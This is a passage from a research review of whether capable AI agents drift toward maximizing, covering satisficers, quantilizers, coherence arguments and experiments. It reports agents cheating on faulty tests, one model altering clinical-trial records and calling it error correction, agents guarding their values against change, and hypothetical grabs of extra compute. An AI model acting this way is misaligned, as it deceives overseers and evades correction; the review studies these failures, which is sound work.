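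Shah didn't think an AI's values had to be perfect either. He said he would be fairly happy to ignore the difference between his current values and those he would hold after ideal reflection. He also thought a grader with some flaws could be adequate if the agent couldn't exploit them. He and Turner disagreed largely about which approach would be harder to get right. Turner thought it would be moderately hard or hard to give an agent the intended values, and very, very hard to make it a grader-optimizer of the intended kind. He took Shah to think both were simply hard. Neither had measurements to support these rough judgements.

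Turner's argument shows that an agent can search hard without directing that search against its own evaluator. This undermines the claim that any imperfect value must lead to catastrophe under strong optimization. But the argument shows only that an agent can avoid deceiving itself about the values it has, which doesn't help if those values are wrong from the start. An agent with a seriously mistaken concept of diamonds could be reflective and honest with itself, yet efficiently produce quartz instead of diamonds.

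Training could also unintentionally produce an agent that cares about its evaluations. One contributor to *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a discussion of models that write out their reasoning, thinks shard theory describes current language models fairly well, in that they are not maximizers and do not treat reward as their goal. But they expect more intelligent models to form an accurate concept of reward and, by default, to treat it as their goal. A model that resembled value-child might then come to resemble evaluation-child.

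Turner expects value-child to foresee changes that would make him care only about approval and to try to prevent them, because he would then do less honest work. An agent that valued quartz would have the same reason to protect its values.

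## Would a very capable agent stay non-maximizing?

An agent may protect its values and still change how it pursues them. If it stops after comparing a hundred plans, or settles for a result that is good enough, it passes up options that rank higher by its own score, and a more capable agent is more likely to notice this. Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a very capable non-maximizer could exist, whether it would keep its design once it could change it, and whether anyone would build it.

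Whether a very capable non-maximizing agent can exist is the easiest of these questions to settle. Dima and colleagues describe agents that aim for a target instead of a maximum, and *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* summarizes a research programme on similar designs. Better predictions would help such an agent hit its target without turning it into a maximizer. Most of the dispute is about whether the agent would stay non-maximizing and what developers would choose.

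### Satisficers with no reason to stay satisficers

A satisficer settles for anything that reaches its target. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, imagines one that values paperclips and has a target of nine. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, it is content. Now suppose that it can rewrite its own code. A maximizer with the same utility function *U* always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one, so

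E[*U* if a maximizer acts] ≥ E[*U* if a satisficer acts].

A satisficer can therefore reach its target by becoming a maximizer. For an agent that can easily modify itself, this may be simpler than working out a complicated plan. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers unless designers prevent this self-modification.

The argument supports a weaker claim than the one in its title. A satisficer that already expects to reach its target is indifferent between staying as it is and becoming a maximizer. This offers little reassurance, because whether it becomes a maximizer then depends on how it breaks ties.

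A commenter found a case in which a satisficer would definitely turn itself into a maximizer. Sally, whose target is nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses them she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so she expects 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten and expect exactly nine, so she rewrites herself. Others pointed out that she could reach the same result by choosing a whole strategy in advance, including the refusal. She would then act like a maximizer in this game but could still choose in her own way whenever several strategies were good enough.

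A different kind of target gives the agent a reason not to become a maximizer. Suppose it scores 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary paperclip maximizer would overshoot that range. But the agent might still use one. If a maximizer would make a million paperclips, the agent could create it with a probability of one in 100,000 and expect ten. A satisficer could also build a maximizing helper to gather resources, and the helper might keep going long after the satisficer had met its own goal.

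One critic thought Armstrong had put the restraint in the wrong place. His satisficer prefers more paperclips without limit, and only the target stops it from acting on that preference. The critic compared this to describing an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and lives under the law, but can exempt himself from the law whenever he likes, and so would not stay honest for long. If the critic is right, restraint lasts only when the agent's values support it.

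### Quantilizers that stay quantilizers

A quantilizer, which picks at random from the better options, seems to have the same defect. A random mixture of plans can never score higher than the best plan in the mixture, so the agent would improve its own score by removing the randomness. A commenter on Gillen's work on soft optimization mentioned that Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, had unpublished results showing that quantilizers could be stable after all. Appel's work has since appeared as *Infrafunctions and robust optimization*.

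Appel gives the agent a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent judges each way of choosing by whichever function in the set rates it lowest, and this worst-case measure is called an infrafunction. For a quantilizer, the set contains every function whose average distance from the visible score is at most ε, taking the average over the default distribution *D*. In other words, the agent treats its score as a corrupted copy of the true one, and knows only that the corruption is small on average over ordinary behaviour. It rates a distribution μ over actions by

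(average score under μ) − ε · (largest value of μ(*a*)/*D*(*a*)).

The second term penalizes making any action much more likely than it was by default. Jessica Taylor and Vanessa Kosoy had already shown that quantilizing is the best response to this kind of uncertainty. Appel places quantilizing in a wider family, in which other assumptions about the corruption lead to stronger optimization, up to nearly full maximization.

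For a quantilizer, this rating equals the guaranteed value that Gillen used to choose *q*. It came to about 0.85 in the example with a thousand plans and a disaster worth −10, where the average error was 0.011. If the agent always took the top plan, that plan would become a thousand times as likely, and the guaranteed value would fall to 1 − 1,000 × 0.011, or −10. An agent that uses this measure therefore has no reason to start maximizing its visible score.

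Appel also proves that the agent can update its infrafunction after new observations so that, judged from the start, no other goal would have served it better. Awkwardly, the update makes the agent's present priorities depend on what it would have done if events had gone differently. Still, the theorem refutes the claim that every randomizing agent will eventually remove its own randomness. Such an agent can be reflectively stable, meaning it would not choose to replace its own way of deciding. It still maximizes its worst-case value, and it stays cautious because that measure includes the caution.

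One commenter objected that most of the difficulty is in making ε small. If the score's average error under the default is small, plans that build a harmful optimizer must be rare by default, and even an ordinary quantilizer will seldom choose one. But designers have to ensure that such plans are rare. Suppose one default plan in 10,000 is to build a maximizer for the score, and these plans score best. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 will then build one 10% of the time, without changing its own design. Using human behaviour as the default may not prevent this, since people who write software sometimes build optimizers.

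The commenter suggested making the agent assume the worst whenever a plan leads outside familiar conditions. This could work with simple, cautious boundaries, but an agent that expects the worst of unfamiliar conditions has a reason to stop people from creating them. Its doubts about its own values could then lead it to control others.

### What money pumps establish

Another reason many writers on AI safety have expected capable agents to become maximizers is that other agents would exploit them if they didn't. Suppose an agent has A, prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. A trader can use what philosophers call a money pump, selling it B, then C, then A, which leaves it where it began but three pennies poorer.

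The step from money pumps to maximizers relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences over prospects, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. An agent behaves as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** it prefers one of any two prospects or is indifferent between them.
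- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it still does when both come mixed with the same chance of some third prospect.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the odds of X are good enough, but not when they are bad enough.

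The theorem doesn't mention exploitation, so it doesn't show that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk a needless loss. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) finds that the other theorems usually cited for this claim don't establish it either. The claim needs a separate argument for each condition. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) offers arguments that he finds compelling for the first three conditions, and a weaker one for Continuity.

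Thornley concentrates on Completeness because Gustafsson's arguments for the other conditions assume it. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg came with an extra dollar. This person has a gap in their preferences, which Completeness rules out. The gap differs from indifference because an extra dollar would settle the choice for someone who was indifferent.

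A trader could try to exploit the gap by offering the egg with the dollar and, if the person declines, a choice between the album and the egg alone. The person might decline and then take the egg alone, ending up a dollar worse off than necessary, but their preferences don't require this. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, a person who declined the egg with the dollar would take the album. If an agent's definite preferences are transitive, and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices, the policy protects it from every pump of this kind without requiring it to act against any preference.

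A commenter claimed to have supplied the missing theorem with a money pump that swaps the agent's goods in whichever direction leads to a loss, arguing that an agent without a preference would not object. The policy prevents this because the agent refuses the swap that would complete the loss. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a formal version of the policy by Petersen, which also makes agents with incomplete preferences immune to money pumps.

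The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that advanced AI would need such complete protection. A money pump can exploit an agent only if somebody knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Even perfectly coherent preferences don't protect an agent from fraud or threats. An agent with cyclic preferences may also have a reason not to repair them. If it prefers C to A, and its repaired successor prefers A to C, the successor will pay for swaps the original agent considers harmful. Bales expects these pressures to push AI towards expected-utility maximization, especially in situations it often meets, but not all the way.

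Even if pressure toward coherence turned an agent into a full utility maximizer, we could infer little about its goals from that, since any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Someone who pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple may want a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. Coherence arguments therefore can't show that a capable agent will have a simple goal about outcomes, the kind that makes power so useful.

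Coherence arguments are also weakest against an absolute rule. An agent that will accept no chance of telling a lie, whatever the reward, violates Continuity. It will pay a penny to avoid any chance of lying, whether 10% or one in a trillion. This may be foolish, but it doesn't produce a guaranteed loss. Barrington's method of rounding small risks to zero is more vulnerable to these arguments, because it violates a principle closely related to Independence. Barrington replies that coherence arguments assume a training reward that depends only on outcomes, whereas this AI's training would also respond to violations of duty. That is a good answer about training, but an AI that later redesigned itself would also need to care about keeping the rule.

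### Would reflection merge many values into one?

Turner's agents have many small values instead of one score, so Armstrong's argument doesn't apply to them directly. But some of Turner's critics expect such an agent to unify its values as it matures. For example, the thousands of reactions that make up a liking for candy give little guidance in a world without candy. An intelligent agent could ask what the reactions had in common, decide that they were for getting sugar, or perhaps pleasure, and plan for that directly. If it did the same with all its values and settled the conflicts between them, it would have combined them into a single goal to pursue everywhere.

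In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2022) opposes the assumption that advanced AI will be a wrapper-mind, meaning a general problem-solver attached to a fixed measure of value. Such an agent can learn anything about the world, but nothing it learns changes its ultimate goal. nostalgebraist argues that values have to be as open to revision as beliefs, because an agent must pick out what it cares about in its picture of the world, and that picture changes as the agent learns. For example, people come to love things they once knew nothing about, and some lose a faith and later regain it.

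*In defense of wrapper minds* accepts that shards are a real stage in the growth of an agent's values, but argues that training pushes agents beyond it. Training keeps changing an agent whose behaviour falls short of the reward. An agent that directly pursued whatever the reward measures would leave little to correct, so prolonged training should tend to produce one. A critic replied that many other agents would leave just as little to correct, including one that stopped exploring and one that broke out of training. A wrapper mind might also pursue something merely correlated with the reward and be clever enough to earn the reward anyway. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect agents that resist further change, but not agents with any particular goal.

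An agent can also work out what a value was for without adopting that purpose. People who learn that a taste for sugar helped their ancestors survive and reproduce don't usually start trying to have as many children as possible. An agent has to use its existing values to decide whether to compile them. If it cares about honesty, it will count the loss of honesty as a reason against compiling, much as Turner's value-child doesn't want to become someone who cares only about approval.

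If the agent's values conflict often enough, this resistance may only delay a merger, since a compromise could serve all of them better than constant struggle. But the result needn't be an ordinary utility function. Appel shows that a geometric average of utility functions is also an infrafunction. Suppose an agent cares equally about craft and friendship, and must choose between two lives, each with all of one and none of the other. Under an ordinary average, either life scores 0.5, and so does a coin toss between them. The geometric average is the square root of the product of the two expected values, so either life scores 0 and the coin toss scores 0.5. An agent that merged its values this way would be unified but very reluctant to sacrifice one value completely for another.

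The line between a wrapper-mind and an agent with revisable values is also less clear than either side suggests. One commenter on the essay imagined an AI that is permanently instructed to maximize paperclips but has to learn from people what a paperclip is. It might discover that paperclips are for holding papers together, and revise its aims accordingly. Another participant thought that human values might be a very complicated fixed goal that people haven't finished working out. A third denied that people are wrapper-minds but thought they could become wrapper-minds, because they can attach their general reasoning to a goal. The fact that people revise their values shows that intelligence can develop a long way without a settled goal, but not that a more capable agent would never settle on one.

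### Do hard tasks need an unrestrained planner?

A participant in MacDermott's thread had a more basic doubt about agents that act on virtues. Consequentialism offers a general recipe for turning intelligence into action, which is to predict the results of each option and take the one that best meets some criterion. The participant had tried hard to think of another and failed. Somebody replied that Aristotle's idea of virtue includes practical wisdom, which covers foreseeing consequences. But an agent with foresight still needs a rule for choosing, and the reply didn't provide one. Filters on acts and Grietzer's formula with two limits are attempts at such a rule, and both let the agent use predictions.

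An agent that plans by consequences doesn't always seek power. MacDermott gives the example of an airline passenger who would rather land somewhere else but doesn't want to seize the controls, because they can't fly a plane. But the critic who had warned him about hard, open-ended tasks expected people to give agents such tasks, for example protecting people from takeover by other AIs. And unless the agent optimizes softly, it will seek more power whenever that makes success even slightly more likely.

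Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often combine: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. He also asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everybody with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The bank example is better evidence, because a model can give the right answer about an imaginary case without being motivated to act on it. Thorstad is right that an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because it would be useful, but this restraint depends on the agent's other values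 being strong enough to hold it back.

MacDermott returned to planning in *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a 2024 dialogue with Gillen. They discussed an AI that could carry out a six-month machine learning research project, which would require it to set objectives, test ideas and revise its plans. The AI might also know how to hack into a server and take over more graphics processors, the chips used for training AI. MacDermott thought it might never see a reason to do so, because it would be a machine for carrying out research projects rather than for getting a project finished by any available means.

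He expected training to produce a stock of mental habits that combine into good research, rather than a list of banned acts, so strategies far from those habits might not occur to the AI. It could plan explicitly for some things and not others. For example, a system might look ahead when playing chess but choose its jokes by repeating ones it had heard. This makes the idea of a planner that serves a virtue somewhat more concrete. The virtue, or the training behind it, would determine which strategies the planner considers, and the AI could know of other strategies without using them.

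Gillen thought research would break down this separation. Researchers constantly notice that they lack something, work out where to find it, and get it. An AI that had learned to do this in thousands of situations would probably do it when it lacked computing power too. He claimed that any truly novel project would have more than ten parts that were further from the AI's training than taking over the processors was. MacDermott could not refute this, but he doubted that such habits would carry over so smoothly. A system can know a fact and fail to retrieve it when a plan needs it. For example, a language model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name her son when given her name.

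Their most useful example about stability was an AI trained to favour a particular researcher's style. MacDermott expected the training to change which ideas the AI thought of, not what it was trying to achieve. Gillen replied that, after six months, the AI might notice that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas, and could then correct the bias by studying how other people generate them. An AI that valued the style for its own sake might keep using it even after learning that the style slowed the research.

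This suggests a test for planning in the service of a virtue. If an AI's kindness works only by keeping theft from coming to mind, a more capable version may treat its failure to consider theft as a blind spot and fix it. An AI that cares about not stealing can think of theft and still reject it. Near the start of the dialogue, Gillen accepted that a planner with prohibitions in its goal could exist and be stable, but he thought giving an AI the right prohibitions would be about as hard as giving it the right goal.

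### What developers and competition would select

Even a perfectly stable design won't protect anyone if developers keep loosening its limits. A commenter on Gillen's soft-optimization proposal expected a constant temptation to let the agent optimize a little more, since each step would do little extra damage and people would notice the dangerous threshold only after crossing it. Early results could also mislead developers. In the example with a thousand plans, halving *q* from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the average value of the ordinary plans the agent picks from 0.951 to 0.976, but it also raises the chance of picking the disaster from 1% to 2%, and the agent's true expected value falls from 0.84 to 0.76. If developers watch only ten decisions after the change, there is about a four-in-five chance that they will see no disaster, only the improvement.

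Developers may face less commercial pressure to drop rules and virtues, which restrain an agent's acts, than to drop weak optimization, which limits its search. A general limit on optimization makes an agent worse at every difficult task, which is why Google DeepMind doubted that it would be worth the lost performance. A rule against lying is a disadvantage only where a lie would help. Customers may even pay more for an honest agent because they can rely on what it says. Developers would still be tempted to weaken any rule or virtue that lost them business.

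*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, suggests that competition may over time select for agents that behave like maximizers, even if nobody designed them that way. It also criticizes the classical picture of a maximizer for assuming unlimited computing power. A perfect maximizer would have to update all its beliefs exactly and compare an exponentially large number of possible futures. Real competition rewards whatever works with limited computation, which can include habits and simple rules.

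Bales points to companies as evidence that incoherent agents can survive competition. Suppose Alice and Bob on a three-person board prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board's majority preferences are then circular, even if each member's preferences are coherent. Many boards still decide by majority vote, so either few people exploit this weakness or voting has benefits that outweigh it. The example is evidence against selection for perfect coherence, but much weaker evidence against selection for ambition, because a company with an incoherent board can still pursue profit ruthlessly.

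Restrained agents might also have to compete with less restrained ones. Nostalgebraist didn't believe wrapper-minds were inevitable, but a commenter replied that somebody would eventually try to run one unless others prevented it. A fixed goal is an obvious way to direct a powerful system and is easy to analyze mathematically. Even if most developers built restrained agents, a single maximizer could create an emergency that made people want to remove the restraints from their own agents.

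Grietzer makes the contrary prediction in The Gradient. He argues that virtues survive both training and natural selection better than goals do, because acting on a virtue tends to produce more of it. When an AI earns a reward by being honest, training strengthens its honesty, and its record gives people a reason to trust it with further work. Acts that serve a goal, however, may not resemble the goal. An AI that wants to cure cancer might spend much of its training raising money, and the rewards could strengthen its interest in money until money became an aim in itself. Grietzer expects agents with virtues to be especially resistant to rogue subroutines of this sort.

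The argument is plausible for training that rewards honest acts. But if developers reward only results, and lies sometimes get better results, training will strengthen lying even in an AI that began with a sincere concern for honesty. A slightly wrong virtue, such as schmonesty, could also reproduce itself. It would earn the same rewards and trust as honesty throughout training, so an AI that had it could become steadily more schmonest.

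## What do experiments on AI systems show?

An ideal experiment would put the same small error into a score for outcomes and into a set of rules, give each to otherwise identical agents, and then make the agents search harder. Most researchers have varied either optimization strength or the use of rules, but not both. Several of the best-known studies instead compare different models or change the situation a model works in.

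### Pushing harder on a flawed score

The most careful measurements concern optimization strength. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the reward models that developers use in RLHF. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, who would have cost too much. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model's preferences, trained smaller proxy models on most of the pairs, and then optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways. One was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the experimenters keep the one that the proxy scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

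With both methods, the gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed the formula

*R* = *d* · (α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the formula predicts that all the gain will have gone. Having fitted the formula to values of *n* up to 1,000, the experimenters used it to predict what would happen up to 60,000, and the prediction held.

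Light-tailed, independent noise could not have produced this decline, so the error must have been heavy-tailed or not independent. A KL penalty, the usual form of soft optimization in RLHF, did no better than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They also optimized two language models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same proxy. The larger model started with better answers and gained less. But its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical for both. The more capable model did not exploit the proxy more, so the damage depended on how hard the experimenters selected for high scores. Two sizes of a GPT-3-era model are a small sample, but the result is a reason not to treat capability and optimization strength as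 the same thing.

The effect doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons. The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4's verdicts were used as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for the models' known tendency to write longer answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. These results bear on Turner's claim that the danger lies in optimizing against a grader, because strong training pressure did harm even without an explicit grader. Turner could reply that the training process, not the trained agent, was doing the optimizing.

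The most recent measurements show how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers to each. In their mathematical model, the gain in true quality can never exceed

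σ · √(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, *K* is the KL divergence allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* passes the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the ceiling, because the data contain too little information about which answers are best.

Because the logarithm grows very slowly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the ceiling by only about 37%, even if every answer were relevant to every prompt. In the experiments, the best gold score at each amount of data closely followed the square root of log *M*, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies. The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to change a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-*n* with a Boltzmann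 optimizer.

All these experiments vary the strength of optimization but not the form of the agent, since every system pursues a score. They confirm that optimizing a flawed score more strongly can do more harm, at least to the quality of a chatbot's answers. None of the systems had a rule that might have stopped the decline. In the experiments with gold scores, a reward model supplied the "true" values.

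### The same planner with different principles

*Moral Rebel Agents* comes closest to testing form on its own. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, simulated a rescue vehicle on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. Each of 1,000 random scenarios contained five victims, five hazardous zones and a safe haven, and a user assigned the vehicle one victim to save before a deadline. Five agents shared the same planning software and differed only in the principles by which they could depart from the plan:

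- The amoral agent went straight for the assigned victim.
- The utilitarian agent also picked up other victims when this raised a utility score.
- The deontic agent pursued the assigned victim but avoided hazardous cells where it could.
- A utilitarian-deontic agent picked up other victims and avoided hazards.
- The dutiful agent did the same, but made a detour only if it could still save the assigned victim.

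The three agents with a prohibition never entered a hazardous cell. The deontic agent also completed more assigned rescues than the amoral one, 81.3% against 72.6%, because the amoral agent's shorter route was often slower. Crossing a hazardous cell took six units of time instead of one. When the experimenters removed this delay, the amoral agent completed every assigned rescue, and the deontic agent completed 81.1%.

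The rule against hazards was correct throughout, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a rule is slightly wrong. One could read the second condition as an accidental test of a rule that is too broad, if the hazards are harmless once they take up no time. On that reading, the error prevents about one rescue in five, which is a limited loss. The experiment doesn't test the more dangerous kind of error, a rule that fails to forbid something terrible.

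The search was also weak. When the utilitarian agent considered a detour, it looked ahead only to picking up the extra victim and gave itself credit for that, without checking whether the assigned victim would die in the meantime. Without the delay for hazards, the utilitarian agent completed 63.3% of assigned rescues, and the utilitarian-deontic agent 50.7%. Adding the dutiful agent's check raised the figure to 81.1%, and the average number of people saved from 1.36 to 1.54. An agent that planned the whole mission would probably have gained less from the check, because the check made up for poor foresight. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues have therefore shown that form matters among weak planners, but not whether it would still matter among strong ones.

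### Rules under pressure from targets

Language models get their rules in a less dependable way, through training and written instructions. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models still follow such rules when the rules get in the way of a target. The benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios in which an agent works with files and software tools. The instructions set ethical, legal or safety limits and a performance target that the agent can't honestly reach or can reach more easily by breaking those limits. In one scenario, an agent must recruit 50 eligible patients for a clinical trial but finds only 30. One model altered the medical records of the other 25 and described this as correcting data errors.

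Each scenario has two versions. One tells the agent that it must reach the target, and the other makes clear that success depends on it. Four language models scored each run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counted as a deliberate violation. In a 2026 update of the benchmark, twelve models had violation rates from 0% to 62.8%, and most were at 25% or higher. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs. Across all the models, 50 pairs of runs had a violation only under the explicit demand, and 30 only under the softer incentive.

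The agents usually understood the rules. Li and colleagues later asked each model to judge its own runs, and seven of the eleven models with any violations recognized at least 82% of their violations as unethical. These failures are therefore little evidence about the effects of slightly wrong rules, because the rules were right and the agents could apply them but often did not follow them. Many of the models seem to have treated a prohibition as a penalty, whereas Li and colleagues recommend training agents to treat it as a filter.

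Small changes in setting also made a large difference. Two scenarios asked the agent to run much the same statistical check on experimental data. When the results were for a journal submission, 66.7% of runs ended in a violation, but when they were for a grant renewal, only 4.5% did. If whether an agent follows a rule depends on such details, its good behaviour in one task is weak evidence that it will behave well in another.

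Newer models were not reliably better. Among nine families of models, the violation rate rose in four and fell in five. Only two of the changes were too large to put down to chance, and both were increases: from 40.0% to 62.8% between two versions of Grok, and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. (Three other families did show a clear fall in the average severity of their conduct.)

### Cheating that spreads

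An agent's behavior can change even if its values, instructions and ability stay the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty and would fail correct code. They could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code to pass the faulty test.

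When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% for a version of GPT-5.6.

Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably contribute. The first is that agents treat acceptance as permission. With no example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when one sentence told them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The second is that agents learn how to cheat from a teammate's cheat. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected.

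The second explanation matters for the dispute about strength because one agent's discovery becomes an option for the whole team. An agent that searches little doesn't have to think of the harmful option itself. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. When no submissions were marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When agents share their work, a limit on each agent's search would therefore give less protection than it appears to.

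Warnings reduced the cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one honest agent posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning. Cheating carried over to new problems within one conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had begun with an empty record. But the difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, and in the large networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

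Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not reflect a more robust kind of motivation, because a model's rate in one test is evidently a poor guide to its character. Vaid mentions an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which the older Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, however, Opus 4.7 committed no violations, while GPT-5.5's violation rate was 21.2%.

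*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a similar weakness in agents that had to maximize the profits of a fictional hedge fund. Recent models kept to this goal when the experimenters tried to divert them from it. But if their context included a record of a weaker agent drifting from the goal, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it. The paper also warns that agents that never drift could be harder to correct and better able to pursue a bad goal over a long period.

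### Consistent preferences, inconsistent conduct

If training were turning language models into maximizers, one early sign might be more consistent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this in 23 models. They drew up 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), chosen so that

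P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] )

matched the answers as closely as possible. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in utility into a probability.

The formula fitted larger models better. Circular preferences became rarer with size and fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires.

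An agent can rank outcomes consistently without searching for the one it ranks highest, just as a person can have orderly preferences and pursue none of them hard. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models choose what they rank highest by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the fitted utilities help predict choices, but naming a painting takes no planning. The larger models also responded unfavorably to a future in which their preferences had reversed, as one would expect of an agent that protects its values. This was also only an answer to a question, and Mazeika and colleagues are clear that it doesn't show models resisting change.

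Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured what models do over longer stretches of work and reached an almost opposite picture. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats, as when it keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Their measure of incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. A maximizer with a wrong goal should fail in the same direction every time, so it should score low on this measure.

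The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. In every setting, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became. This was partly because hard problems take longer, but the pattern also held when Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same problem. The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear.

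Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as behaviour becomes steadier. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.16 is variance, and a large model has an error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance. Incoherence is 40% for the small model and 60% for the large one, although the large model's behaviour varies much less.

The two studies can be reconciled, because a model can give consistent answers about what it prefers and still act erratically when carrying out a long plan. Hägele and colleagues produced something similar on a small scale by training models to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

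Erratic agents have little effective optimization strength over long tasks, so these results fit the view that present systems do limited damage because they can't pursue anything very well. Erratic behavior offers no lasting protection, though. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to their number, and Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to help too. Their experiments also didn't test tasks with badly specified goals, which are the subject of the dispute about graceful failure. The researchers worry that where the training objective is wrong, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve and the other sources of error shrink.

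### Drifting into more and more

Some failures on long tasks follow a pattern. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, simple tasks in which more is not always better. In one, the model had to keep two quantities near their targets while random events pushed them up and down. In another, it divided ten units between two goals at each step, with diminishing returns on each goal, so a balanced split was best. Each model attempted each task ten times. Each attempt lasted 100 steps, and the model was shown its reward after every step.

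Both models could keep a single quantity near its target. With two, they often did well for a while and then began to increase one of them without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini began raising the amount it added to one quantity by five units each time, with a few interruptions. By the end it was adding 325 units at once, and the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target. In a run of the balancing task, Claude 3.5 Haiku split its ten units fairly evenly at first, but by the eleventh step it was giving all ten to one goal, and it continued to do so until the end. A hint about the need for balance helped considerably but did not remove the problem.

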